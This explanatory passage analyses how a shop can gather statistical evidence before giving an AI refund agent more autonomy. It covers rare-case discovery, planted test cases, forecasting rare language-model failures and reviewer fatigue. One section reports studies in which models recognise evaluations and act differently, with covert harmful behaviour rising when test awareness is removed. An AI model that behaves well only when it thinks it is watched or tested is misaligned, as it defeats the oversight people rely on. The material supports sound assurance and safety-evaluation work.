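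Their figures come from mathematical scenarios with illustrative targets, so they don't show how often coarse logs mislead assessors in practice. The scenarios also assume that every log entry is correct. Another calculation drops the assumption that cases are independent. In it, if the assessor has any doubt about independence, confidence rises at first as clean cases accumulate but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long clean run could also mean that conditions have stayed easy.

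### Where the stated beliefs come from

The main objection to these methods is that the stated beliefs may have no good basis. In the car example, lowering the prior confidence from 90% to 10% multiplies the required mileage by seven. The person who states the belief may also want the system promoted. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, call the arithmetic of such confidence "very much a research topic" and expect assessors to rely on qualitative judgement in many cases.

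Experts have been badly wrong about carefully verified systems. Bishop and his co-authors mention the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket, which had a design fault that was certain to destroy it. In a later paper, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, add the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant. They also calculate what a small doubt does to a strong claim. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, and thinks it could fail once in a thousand if the claim is wrong. The highest failure probability to expect on the next use is

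0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

That is ten thousand times the claimed rate, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. Showing an even lower rate with the same confidence would hardly reduce it.

Defenders of the conservative method reply that nobody can avoid such beliefs. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider expert judgement inevitable because safety claims are rarely certain. A company that deploys a new system already believes it is reasonably safe. Writing that belief down as a number lets others question it, and one or two beliefs are easier to defend than a complete prior.

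Evidence can also support the number. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the share of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that later proved as good as their developers had claimed. Salako and Muhammad describe formal interviews in which experts say how surprised they would be by various outcomes, and recommend repeating the calculation with every value that remains defensible. Strigini (2025) proposes backup claims, such as a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 even if the main claim of one in ten million is wrong. Suppose an assessor has 10% doubt about the main claim and, without a backup claim, would assume a rate of one in 100 if the main claim is wrong. Being certain of the backup claim lowers the expected failure probability from about one in 1,000 to one in 100,000.

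This reply makes a convincing case for writing beliefs down, but it doesn't justify any particular number. The 2024 paper itself calls for companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have been wrong, and by how much. A shop giving its first agent more autonomy has no such history of its own.

A shop can at least check whether the disagreement matters. If the owner is 90% confident that the agent fails on at most 0.1% of refunds, and the accountant is only 50% confident, the owner needs 83 clean cases to support a failure rate below 1% and the accountant needs 326. The busy shop receives 326 cases within two days, so it can use the larger number. The quiet shop would need 42 working days for the smaller number and 163 for the larger. A confident prior would therefore save the quiet shop the most time, but that shop also has the fewest cases for testing whether the confidence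 is justified.

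## How quickly rare situations turn up

The busy shop can collect 326 clean cases within two days, but a request that comes up once a month probably won't be among them. The shop can plan its observation period around month-ends and seasons, whose dates are known, but it can't predict when most edge cases will come up, such as a customer returning half of a gift that somebody else bought with a voucher.

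If a situation arises at random, on average *r* times a day, the chance that it stays away for *T* days is e^(−*rT*). The chance of meeting it at least once is therefore

1 − e^(−*rT*).

The table applies this formula to the Cloud Security Alliance's three periods and to all fourteen weeks together.

| Average gap between occurrences | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 14 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
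| A week | 86% | 98% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| A month | 37% | 60% | 84% | 96% |
| Three months | 14% | 26% | 46% | 66% |
| A year | 4% | 7% | 14% | 24% |

For a 95% chance of encountering a situation, the observation period must be about three times the average gap between occurrences, as in the zero-failure rule. That means three months for a monthly situation and three years for a yearly one. One encounter is also weak evidence that the agent can handle the situation, and the chance of encountering a monthly situation at least twice in eight weeks is only 55%.

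The time between occurrences of a rare problem depends on traffic. If one request in 6,000 involves the problem, it comes up about every 20 working days at the busy shop and about every 12 years at the quiet shop. The chance that it comes up during an eight-week observation period is 86% at the busy shop and 1% at the quiet shop.

### Many rare kinds together

Rare situations can be common as a group. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd request, and each arises once in 1,000 days on average. The shop then gets about one odd request a day. After 56 days, the expected number of kinds it hasn't seen is

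1,000 × e^(−56/1,000) ≈ 946.

After eight weeks with one unusual situation a day, the shop has encountered about 54 kinds. It would take nearly two years to encounter half of all the kinds and more than eight years to encounter 95%.

If there are only ten kinds and each arises once every ten days on average, the shop also gets about one odd request a day. But after 56 days, there is a 96% chance it has seen all ten. A team that counts odd requests without recording their kinds can't tell these two situations apart.

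The difference matters most if the shop corrects the agent whenever a new kind appears. Eight weeks of corrections eliminate nearly all unfamiliar requests if there are ten kinds, but only reduce them from 1 a day to 0.95 if there are 1,000.

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, makes this argument about self-driving cars in slides for a NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). He imagines a car that encounters one unsafe surprise every million miles and asks what its developer has gained after a billion miles of testing.

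| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of the same kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | All, about ten times each | 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing every kind seen | With luck, no more surprises | 1.01 million miles |

Statisticians say that a distribution has a *heavy tail* when it contains so many rare kinds of event that they matter together, even though each is negligible alone. Koopman writes in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that such a tail could make a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing unworkable.

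His figures are hypothetical, and on one slide he puts a question mark after the words "Heavy Tail Distribution". A later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives a better reason to expect a heavy tail: many edge cases are new combinations of ordinary things. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and go, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign. Even twenty ordinary features of a refund request, such as a gift, a voucher or a missing receipt, can be combined into 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

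Koopman adds that even correcting a known problem may not work. He cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. He thinks developers can't catch every edge case, so the useful question is whether they can catch enough to make the remaining risk acceptable.

Far fewer kinds of situations arise at a refund desk than on a city street, and many combinations of features need no special treatment. The shop therefore can't assume that its cases have a heavy tail, but it can look for signs of one in its record.

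### Estimating what is still missing

During the Second World War, Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed an estimate of how much a sample has missed, as part of their work on breaking German codes. If *n* cases contain *f*₁ kinds that appear exactly once, the chance that the next case is of an unseen kind is about

*f*₁/*n*.

This *Good–Turing estimate* works because a case in the record would have been new to someone who had seen all the others only if its kind appears exactly once. That is true of *f*₁ of the *n* cases, so the chance that the next case is new should be about *f*₁/*n*.

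Suppose the busy shop sorts its first 2,000 requests into kinds and finds 14 kinds that appear only once. The estimate is 14/2,000, or 0.7%, so at 300 requests a day the clerk should expect about two of a kind the agent has never handled. The estimate is rough because it depends on a small count. If another six kinds appear exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of 0.2% to 1.2%.

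The shop can use the same calculation to distinguish the two situations that looked alike, without knowing how many rare kinds exist. With 1,000 rare kinds, about 53 of the 56 odd requests would be the only one of their kind, so the next odd request would have a 95% chance of being a kind the shop hasn't seen. With ten kinds, probably none of the requests would be the only one of its kind, and the chance would be under 1%.

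If the agent handled all 2,000 requests correctly, the zero-failure rule already limits its failure rate to 0.15%, which is stricter than 0.7%. The Good–Turing estimate is still useful because it estimates how much of next month's work will be unfamiliar. To check how the agent handles unfamiliar requests, the shop can look at the first request of each kind in the record. Suppose the record contains 60 kinds, and for 54 of them the agent either decided the first request correctly or passed it to the clerk. If it mishandles unfamiliar requests equally often in future, it will get about 10% of the unfamiliar 0.7% wrong, or one request a week.

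That figure could be too low, since the kinds that have not appeared yet are rarer and may be harder. It also depends on the agent noticing that a request is unusual. Robotaxi companies rely on remote assistants for situations their cars can't resolve, but Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in these situations and so may not ask for help.

### Stopping when little is new

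A *discovery curve* plots the number of kinds of situation seen against the number of cases observed. It rises steeply at first and flattens as new kinds become scarce. Its slope at any point is roughly the Good–Turing estimate, so a team can end an observation period when the slope falls below a level it chose beforehand.

Researchers have developed this idea for *fuzzing*, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats the program's different behaviours as species and uses ecologists' statistics for estimating how many species a survey has missed. If no error has appeared, the Good–Turing estimate also gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one, since an error would be a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how to extend the curve beyond the inputs generated so far, so a tester can estimate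 what a longer campaign would achieve.

An estimator from ecology does this with the number of kinds seen exactly twice, *f*₂. After *m* further cases, the chance that the next one is new falls to about

(*f*₁/*n*) × e^(−2*f*₂*m*/(*nf*₁)).

With 14 kinds seen once and six seen twice, the shop would need about 4,500 more requests to bring the chance down from 0.7% to 0.1%. That would take the busy shop another 15 working days, for a total of 22. The forecast is probably optimistic, because the formula treats the unseen kinds as about equally common, and the rarest take much longer to appear. The shop should recalculate the estimate as requests come in rather than fix the end date from the first forecast.

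The quiet shop benefits in a different way. If 24 of its 80 requests in eight weeks are each the only one of their kind, the estimate is 30%. That figure would discourage anyone from assuming that the agent had seen most of its work, even if it had made no mistakes.

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 has a similar aim for hazards that arise when no part is broken but the system as designed can't cope with the situation. The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour, and developers have to shrink the group that is both unknown and hazardous. They can evaluate the risk of known scenarios directly but need statistics-based testing for unknown ones (*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, 2024). The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but gives no figures for the number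 or probability of hazardous scenarios, according to the literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). A discovery curve from test drives could supply part of the evidence, but the developer would still have to choose and justify the level at which to stop.

### What counts as a new kind

The estimate depends on how finely the team sorts its cases. The same 2,000 requests could give very different results:

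| How the shop sorts requests | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next request is new |
|---|---|---|
| By reason for the return | 0 | 0% |
| By reason, product type and payment method | 14 | 0.7% |
| Also by the customer's order history | 420 | 21% |

A team in a hurry can therefore reach any threshold by merging categories. People in the car industry disagree about what counts as an edge case. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Waymo's difficulties with school buses are too common to be classed as edge cases. Koopman calls anything an edge case if the training data contained too little of it, however common it is on the road. For a refund desk, it is sensible to put two requests in different categories if the difference between them should change the agent's decision. The use of a voucher might change it, but the colour of a kettle shouldn't. The shop should write down its categories before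 the period starts and have someone with no stake in the outcome assign requests to them.

Sorting by what a person considers relevant has its own weakness, because small changes in wording can change how a language model responds. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a model to reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each and estimated how often several small models would comply. Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for one rewording with the same meaning. This was the worst of the 25 versions, and requests for harmful content may be unusually sensitive to wording. Still, the result shows that an agent can handle one request correctly and fail on another that a person would put in the same category.

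Good–Turing also assumes that future cases come from the same mix as past ones. If the shop starts to sell furniture, the earlier estimate no longer applies. Even without a new product, an unusual week can distort the estimate. A batch of 250 identical kettle returns adds 250 to *n* and nothing to *f*₁, so the estimate falls from 0.70% to 0.62% although the agent has seen no new kind of case.

A larger fleet doesn't always find rare situations sooner. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Yoshida describes a December power cut in San Francisco that stalled hundreds of Waymo's robotaxis at once. A thousand cars in one city cover a thousand times the distance of one, but they go through the same number of power cuts. For such events, *r* is a rate per city, and adding cars increases only the damage. Similarly, a vendor with agents in a thousand shops will find individual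 customers' tricks sooner than a vendor with one, but will wait just as long for a failure of the payment network that all the shops use.

A count of kinds also ignores how much harm each could do. Suppose one kind of mistake costs $20 and arises once in 10,000 requests, while another costs $4,000 and arises once in 100,000. The second kind is ten times rarer but costs the shop an average of 4 cents per request, twenty times the first kind's 0.2 cents. The busy shop encounters it about once in 333 working days, so an eight-week period will probably end without it. Similarly, *When and How Severely* (2026), a study of driving models with noisy sensor data, finds that two kinds of disturbance can cause the same average error in the planned path but carry different risks, because one produces mostly mild changes and the other mostly severe ones. A stopping rule should therefore require more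 evidence where a mistake would be expensive.

### Planted cases and replayed requests

The shop can test a situation it can already describe without waiting for it to occur. AWS plants invented cases in a small share of live traffic and checks whether the agent calls the expected tools in the expected order. It keeps the results out of its production metrics. The shop should likewise keep planted cases out of its discovery curve, because they would make rare kinds of situation look more common than they are.

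Planting rare cases can be much faster than waiting for them. If the clerk can think of 200 of the 1,000 rare kinds, the shop can test all 200 in a day, nearly four times as many as it would see in eight weeks. But 800 kinds remain, and after eight weeks the shop will still not have seen about 756 of them. Koopman writes in his slides that simulation and closed test tracks both test only "things you have thought of". Fixing every fault a simulation reveals doesn't solve this. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) invoke the "pesticide paradox", an older idea from software testing: a system that passes a set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find.

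The shop can measure how well it anticipates rare situations by comparing the clerk's list with what later turns up. If 54 rare kinds of situation appear in eight weeks and 11 of them were on the list, the shop anticipated about a fifth. If 50 had been on the list, the shop would have a much stronger case for a shorter period.

Replaying old requests to the AI system removes most of the need to invent test cases. The busy shop handles about 75,000 requests a year, and its archive includes those from last Christmas. A situation that arises once a year on average has a 63% chance of appearing in one year's archive, compared with 14% in an eight-week trial. The system's decisions can be checked against the clerks', although some of the clerks' decisions will be wrong.

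OpenAI uses this approach to test language models before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue that most evaluations cover too little, don't represent real use, and are recognisable as tests. They instead take conversations from an earlier deployment, remove identifying details, keep the opening of each, and let the new model write the next response. They then count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the team tested four GPT-5-series models on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at any data from its actual use.

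Even that many conversations are too few to measure rare failures. According to *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would occur about once in two and a half years at the busy shop, but 5,000 times a day in a service with a billion messages a day.

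OpenAI also repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and found that the results predicted failure rates in real use surprisingly well. If the same holds for refunds, the quiet shop could replay a larger shop's archive. But a replay contains no situations that are new this year, and customers can't react to the agent's decisions.

### Forecasting failures from smaller samples

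Some researchers try to predict failures that have not yet occurred in any test. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so a request that causes no failure on one try may still cause one if it is repeated a thousand times. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When the model gave its single most likely answer to each, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they drew 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

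Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*, *p*. They use the most dangerous queries in a small sample to forecast the most dangerous one in a much larger deployment:

1. They measure *p* for each of, say, 1,000 queries.
2. They convert each *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). For many distributions, the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed them.
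3. They fit a line through the ten highest scores.
4. They extend the line to the share 1/*n*, which gives the forecast for a deployment with *n* queries.

Suppose the worst of 100 refund requests, meaning the one most likely to make the agent overpay, does so once in 10⁶ tries, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10⁴. If the exponent, which fell by a third from 6 to 4, falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 will make the agent overpay about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A trial of 1,000 requests would almost certainly show no overpayment.

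Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the results were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes and models in their main test. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but forecasts that accurate can still distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a hundred.

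Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of saying the same thing. The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, and they assumed that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the sample.

Even if that assumption holds, the sample can miss a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, show mathematically that the method usually forecasts too much risk, which is the safer error. But the forecast can be too low if the sample contains no queries of a rare, dangerous kind. They built two tasks with this problem. In one, a language model has to keep a password secret, and a few prompts in the deployment are optimised to extract it. In the other, a simulated agent crosses a grid, and a few of the layouts are full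 of hazards. The small sample usually contains none of the dangerous cases, while the deployment contains about three. Additional training made both systems' failures easier to forecast, but the training data included the dangerous kind of case, so a developer must already know about it.

Schwarzer and Niekum also point out that the worst query in a deployment can exceed the forecast. Even when the forecast is perfect, this happens in 63% of large deployments. That figure comes from the encounter formula, with one query expected above the forecast level.

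Other researchers try to reduce the number of samples the measurement needs. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations so that it misbehaves more often, sample answers from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, and can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a related method, which estimates rare harmful behaviour in the small model Qwen 3 4B by gradually mixing it with an unsafe one. A commenter objects that the unsafe model may fail differently from the original. If the two models use different words to insult people, the estimate can miss the original's insults almost entirely.

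*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a method for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps, just as a one in a million chance can be split into six successive chances of one in ten. The paper notes that methods that search for dangerous inputs often find none when the event is very rare, and then estimate its probability as zero.

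The refund shop could use a simple version of these ideas by running each old request a hundred times and examining those that sometimes go wrong. Angell and colleagues' faster methods need access to the model's internals, so the vendor would have to apply them. The vendor might then be able to forecast how often the agent will overpay on faulty kettles. But if the vendor's sample contains no gift bought with a voucher, the shop still has to plant such a request or wait for one.

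## Whether a record at one level holds at the next

After four weeks at the second level, the busy shop has a record of 6,000 recommendations. A clerk checked each one before any money moved. The shop now wants to use this record to decide whether to let the agent pay refunds without that check, which the agent has never done.

### Accepted recommendations and correct ones

The Cloud Security Alliance states the condition for leaving the second level in two ways. Its description of the level requires an acceptance rate above 95%, while its table of gates requires accuracy above 95%. The two rates are guaranteed to match only if the reviewer approves every correct recommendation and rejects every wrong one.

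Suppose the agent gets a share *e* of its recommendations wrong. If the clerk catches a share *s* of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects a share *f* of the correct ones, the acceptance rate is

1 − *es* − (1 − *e*)*f*.

The table gives the acceptance rate for a clerk who never rejects a correct recommendation (*f* = 0).

| Agent's accuracy | Clerk catches every mistake | Catches 80% | Catches 50% | Catches 20% |
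|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 98.4% | 99% | 99.6% |
| 95% | 95% | 96% | 97.5% | 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 92% | 95% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 84% | 90% | 96% |

An agent that is wrong a fifth of the time can therefore pass if its clerk catches only one mistake in five. But if the clerk rejects 6% of correct recommendations because of their wording, even a faultless agent has an acceptance rate of 94% and stays at its current level.

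The Alliance lists approval fatigue among the main risks of the second level. Fatigue also raises the acceptance rate, so an agent qualifies to work without reviewers sooner when they are tired. The healthcare IT team in the Alliance's example measured review effort and the quality of recommendations as well as approvals, but the Alliance reports only the approval figure, which doesn't show how closely the reviewers were reading.

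Weber and Taneja call this problem automation complacency and cite Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 paper on how people use automation. Their promotion rule is vulnerable to it because the rule requires a falling correction rate. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its recommendations wrong throughout, and the clerk catches 90% of the mistakes in the first week but only 60% in the fourth. The correction rate falls from 4.5% to 3%. With a ceiling of 5%, the agent now meets both conditions on corrections, although its error rate is the same and the clerk is catching fewer mistakes.

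Hasty reviewing can also make an agent look worse. In Sato's scoring, an agent that asks for help loses points for raising a trivial question if a person approves in less than a set time, 30 seconds by default. A reviewer who approves everything after five seconds would make a careful agent look like one that asks too often.

The shop can carry out the seeded checks that Weber and Taneja recommend by replacing some of the agent's recommendations with wrong ones and counting how many the clerk rejects. The payment system has to block any planted refund that the clerk approves.

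Suppose the clerk catches 12 of 20 planted mistakes and rejects 3% of the agent's own recommendations, all of them wrong. The agent's error rate is then about 3%/0.6, or 5%. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted mistakes, the 95% range for the clerk's catch rate is 36% to 81%, so the agent's error rate could be anywhere from 3.7% to 8.3%. If the clerk catches 60 out of 100, the range for the agent's error rate narrows to 4.3% to 6%. The busy shop can plant 100 mistakes in four weeks by adding five a day. The quiet shop gets only 40 requests in that time, so if it planted 100, its clerk would see more planted mistakes than real recommendations.

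The estimate also assumes that the agent's mistakes are as easy to spot as the planted ones. Almost any clerk would catch a planted refund for an order that doesn't exist, so catching one is weak evidence that the clerk is attentive.

Another remedy is to hide the agent's recommendation on a random tenth of requests until the clerk has decided. The busy shop would get 600 independent comparisons in four weeks, but somebody would have to settle the disagreements, since the clerk is sometimes wrong too. At the agent's first level, the clerk already decides before seeing the recommendation, so the record there may be a better measure of the agent's accuracy than the record at the second level, where the clerk sees the agent's answer first.

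### Payments that no clerk checks first

With a good clerk, the second-level record has a different weakness because it reflects the work of both the agent and the clerk. If the agent gets 3% of refunds wrong and the clerk catches 80% of those, 0.6% of refunds go out wrong. That rises to 3% once the agent is promoted and the clerk stops checking.

The difference matters most for critical incidents. Suppose the agent proposes a four-figure payment to a fraudster once in 2,000 requests, and the clerk stops nine out of ten of these payments.

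| | Second level, four weeks | Third level, eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Requests at the busy shop | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Payments to fraudsters that go through, on average | 0.3 | 6 |
| Chance of no critical incident | 74% | 0.2% |

The agent will probably leave the second level with a clean record and almost certainly fail at the third. The shop can avoid this by counting blocked proposals as incidents, which lowers the chance of a clean record at the second level to 5%.

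Corrections also become a poor measure of quality once the clerk stops checking. Weber and Taneja demote an agent automatically if its correction rate exceeds a limit. But in their top tier, people intervene only when exceptions arise, so the rate can fall after promotion even if the agent gets worse. The system's automatic checks on output quality then have to detect the decline.

Promotion also gives the agent new things to do. In the Alliance's framework, an agent at the third level can trigger other workflows, use credentials and coordinate with other agents. At the fourth, it can request temporary extra privileges and negotiate its own boundaries within policy. The second-level record contains no unsupervised examples of these actions, so it can't be used to put an upper limit on how often they go wrong. If the payment service stops responding halfway through a refund, the clerk at the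 second level notices and checks whether the money has left, but an agent at the third level may pay again. The Alliance's security tests are designed to find weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, so they may not reveal a double payment.

When a clerk intervenes, the shop may also be unable to tell whether the intervention was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe this problem for a car's safety monitor. If the car brakes and no crash follows, that doesn't show it needed to brake. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, including how other road users would have reacted, and the answer depends on their model. Likewise, if the clerk rejects a refund that the agent recommended for a suspicious customer, the shop may never learn whether the agent was right.

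The Alliance and Sato both compare an agent to a new employee who earns responsibility. But as Shajari (2026) points out in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, a company can trust an employee with more authority partly because professional duties, a career and the law still restrain that person after supervision ends. An agent has no career to lose, so ending supervision may remove the main restraint on it.

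### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also make different decisions when nobody checks them, even if it has no intention to deceive. Its instructions at the second level might tell it that a clerk will review its proposal, while those at the third might tell it to pay. A language model's answers depend on its instructions, so the same request can lead to a different decision.

Most of the evidence on this question comes from safety tests, in which models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports a rate of 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful answers, compared with 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Since these are different models, the gap doesn't show how much the training raised the rate.

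Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a clearer example of change during training. The share of tests in which it mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80%, according to Anthropic's report on the model, cited in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). Such rates also depend heavily on the test. *EvalDetectBench* cites another study in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs, far above Hobbhahn's figure.

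Recognising a test can change what a model does. According to Hobbhahn, covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of tests of model behaviour. Li and colleagues note that a model may instead behave badly in a test because it thinks its actions have no consequences. Such an agent might become more careful once it handles real money.

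Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models can recognise a test when asked. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model to sort them. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random one from real use, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest closed model from each of three developers did better than its predecessors.

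The models were asked whether they were being tested, so these results don't show how often they consider the question unprompted. The models also raised many false alarms. In a separate comparison, six models classified real coding conversations as tests about half the time. A model that often mistakes real work for a test might behave well in both, but it isn't safe to assume so.

A model's answers are also a poor guide to whether its internal activations distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that each of six open-weight models had a layer whose activations separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to 1,000 test prompts showed no awareness of being tested, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers did show awareness.

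This makes a falling rate hard to interpret. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples in Apollo Research's evaluation, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may mention them less often. High rates are also a problem. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

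None of these studies compares the same agent at two autonomy levels. A refund agent that advises a real clerk about real customers is not being tested, so the figures don't give the chance that it will behave differently after promotion. They do cast doubt on results from requests that the shop plants to test the agent, because if the agent can recognise these as tests, its good results may not extend to real customers. The shop could check this by asking the same model to sort a mixture of planted and real requests. If the model answers honestly and does no better than guessing, it is unlikely to treat the two differently.

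### Why a longer period adds little

Suppose the owner thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent gets one refund in 1,000 wrong at both levels. The owner gives the remaining 10% to the possibility that it gets one in 1,000 wrong while a clerk checks its work, and one in 50 wrong afterwards. Both possibilities predict the same record at the second level, so that record can't help the owner choose between them. The doubt is still 10% after 100 clean refunds, and still 10% after 100,000. The owner should expect an error rate after promotion of

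0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%,

however long the agent stays at the second level. By contrast, 100 clean refunds at the third level reduce the doubt to 1.6%.

Waiting helps a little if the agent can't always tell whether a clerk will check. If it mistakes 5% of second-level requests for unchecked ones, it makes about 12 errors in 6,000 requests instead of 6. But a difference that small could be chance, and the shop would have to find all the errors to see it.

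Collecting a few cases under the new conditions is usually quicker. The shop can let the agent pay ten refunds a day while the clerk approves the rest, as in the first stage of the schedule described earlier. Somebody then checks all ten. Once there are too many to check, the shop can check a random sample, picked only after the agent has decided so that it can't treat the sampled refunds differently.

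### Restarting the clock

The agent may also change while the shop is observing it. The simplest response is to restart the observation period after each change, but an agent that changes often could then never complete the Alliance's 14 weeks.

Suppose a shop's trial requires an AI agent to observe for two weeks, recommend for four, and pay refunds by itself for eight, but the vendor switches to the newest model every seven weeks. If each switch sends the agent back to the first level, it pays refunds by itself for only one week before starting again. If a switch restarts only the current period, the agent reaches the third level after six weeks and stays there, because it never completes eight weeks with the same model. The shop can instead ask the vendor to keep one version for the whole trial.

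Deciding what counts as a change is harder. Shajari's list includes updates to an agent's prompt, tools, memory, learned skills and the software that runs it. Many agents change in these ways every day. Weber and Taneja's agent stores each human correction and uses it to guide later answers, often within hours. If every such change restarted the trial, only agents that nobody corrected would finish one. The shop could treat learning from corrections as part of the system it is testing, and restart the trial only if somebody changes how that learning works.

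The standard for a correct answer can also change. Weber and Taneja distinguish a decline in the agent's performance from a change in the expert's methods or in the evaluation criteria. They recommend revising the scoring and recalculating the old results when the criteria change. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, for example, some refunds that were correct under the old rule would be mistakes under the new one. The clerk can mark the old requests again under the new rule, without waiting for new requests.

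### Scores that fade with time

Sato lets old evidence fade gradually. Each of an agent's five scores moves back towards a neutral starting value, by default 0.5, when nothing new happens. The speed depends on a *half-life*, the time in which the gap between the score and the starting value shrinks by half. With an ordinary half-life of *H* days, a score *s* becomes

0.5 + (*s* − 0.5) × 2^(−*t*/*H*)

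after *t* idle days. Sato's booking agent, idle for 45 days after its first thirty sessions, illustrates the default half-lives.

| Score | Half-life | Before | After 45 days, by the formula | After 45 days, in Sato's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence matches what the policy permits | 60 days | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Asks for help at the right moments | 45 days | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
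| Reaches its goals | 30 days | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.685 |
| Seldom has to undo its own steps | 30 days | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.715 |
| Adapts after a refusal | 45 days | 0.91 | 0.705 | 0.705 |

The last two columns differ because the draft requires only that at least half the gap disappear within one half-life, and lets whoever builds the system choose the exact curve. The draft also contradicts itself about low scores, since one rule forbids any score from rising without new evidence and another lets a score below 0.5 drift up towards 0.5.

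These half-lives count from the last event that affected the score, so they measure inactivity. The scores of an agent that works every day hardly fade. If the vendor replaces that agent's model overnight, fading alone will not lower its scores, because new events keep restarting the count. Scores do fade during a quiet month, even though the agent may not have changed.

The shop could instead discount each case by its age. This would gradually remove evidence about an earlier model, but it would also limit how much evidence the shop can accumulate. With a half-life of 30 days, the discounted total levels off at about 43 days' worth of cases. For the busy shop, that is about 9,300 cases, enough for an upper bound of 0.03% if all of them are clean. For the quiet shop, it is about 62 cases, which gives a bound of nearly 5% no matter how long the shop waits.

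### Valid evidence that no longer applies

Neither a full reset nor gradual fading of the record accounts for what has changed. Shajari calls a piece of evidence *valid* if it is still sound as a record of what happened, and *applicable* if the current situation meets the conditions under which it was collected. Evidence must be both to support an agent's authority.

In Shajari's example, a company tests a trading agent under assumptions about market volatility and how easily the agent can buy and sell. A severe market disruption then breaks those assumptions. The agent has not changed and the test results are still valid, but they no longer justify letting it trade alone. The company might lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval or restrict it to recommendations until the market recovers or new evidence arrives.

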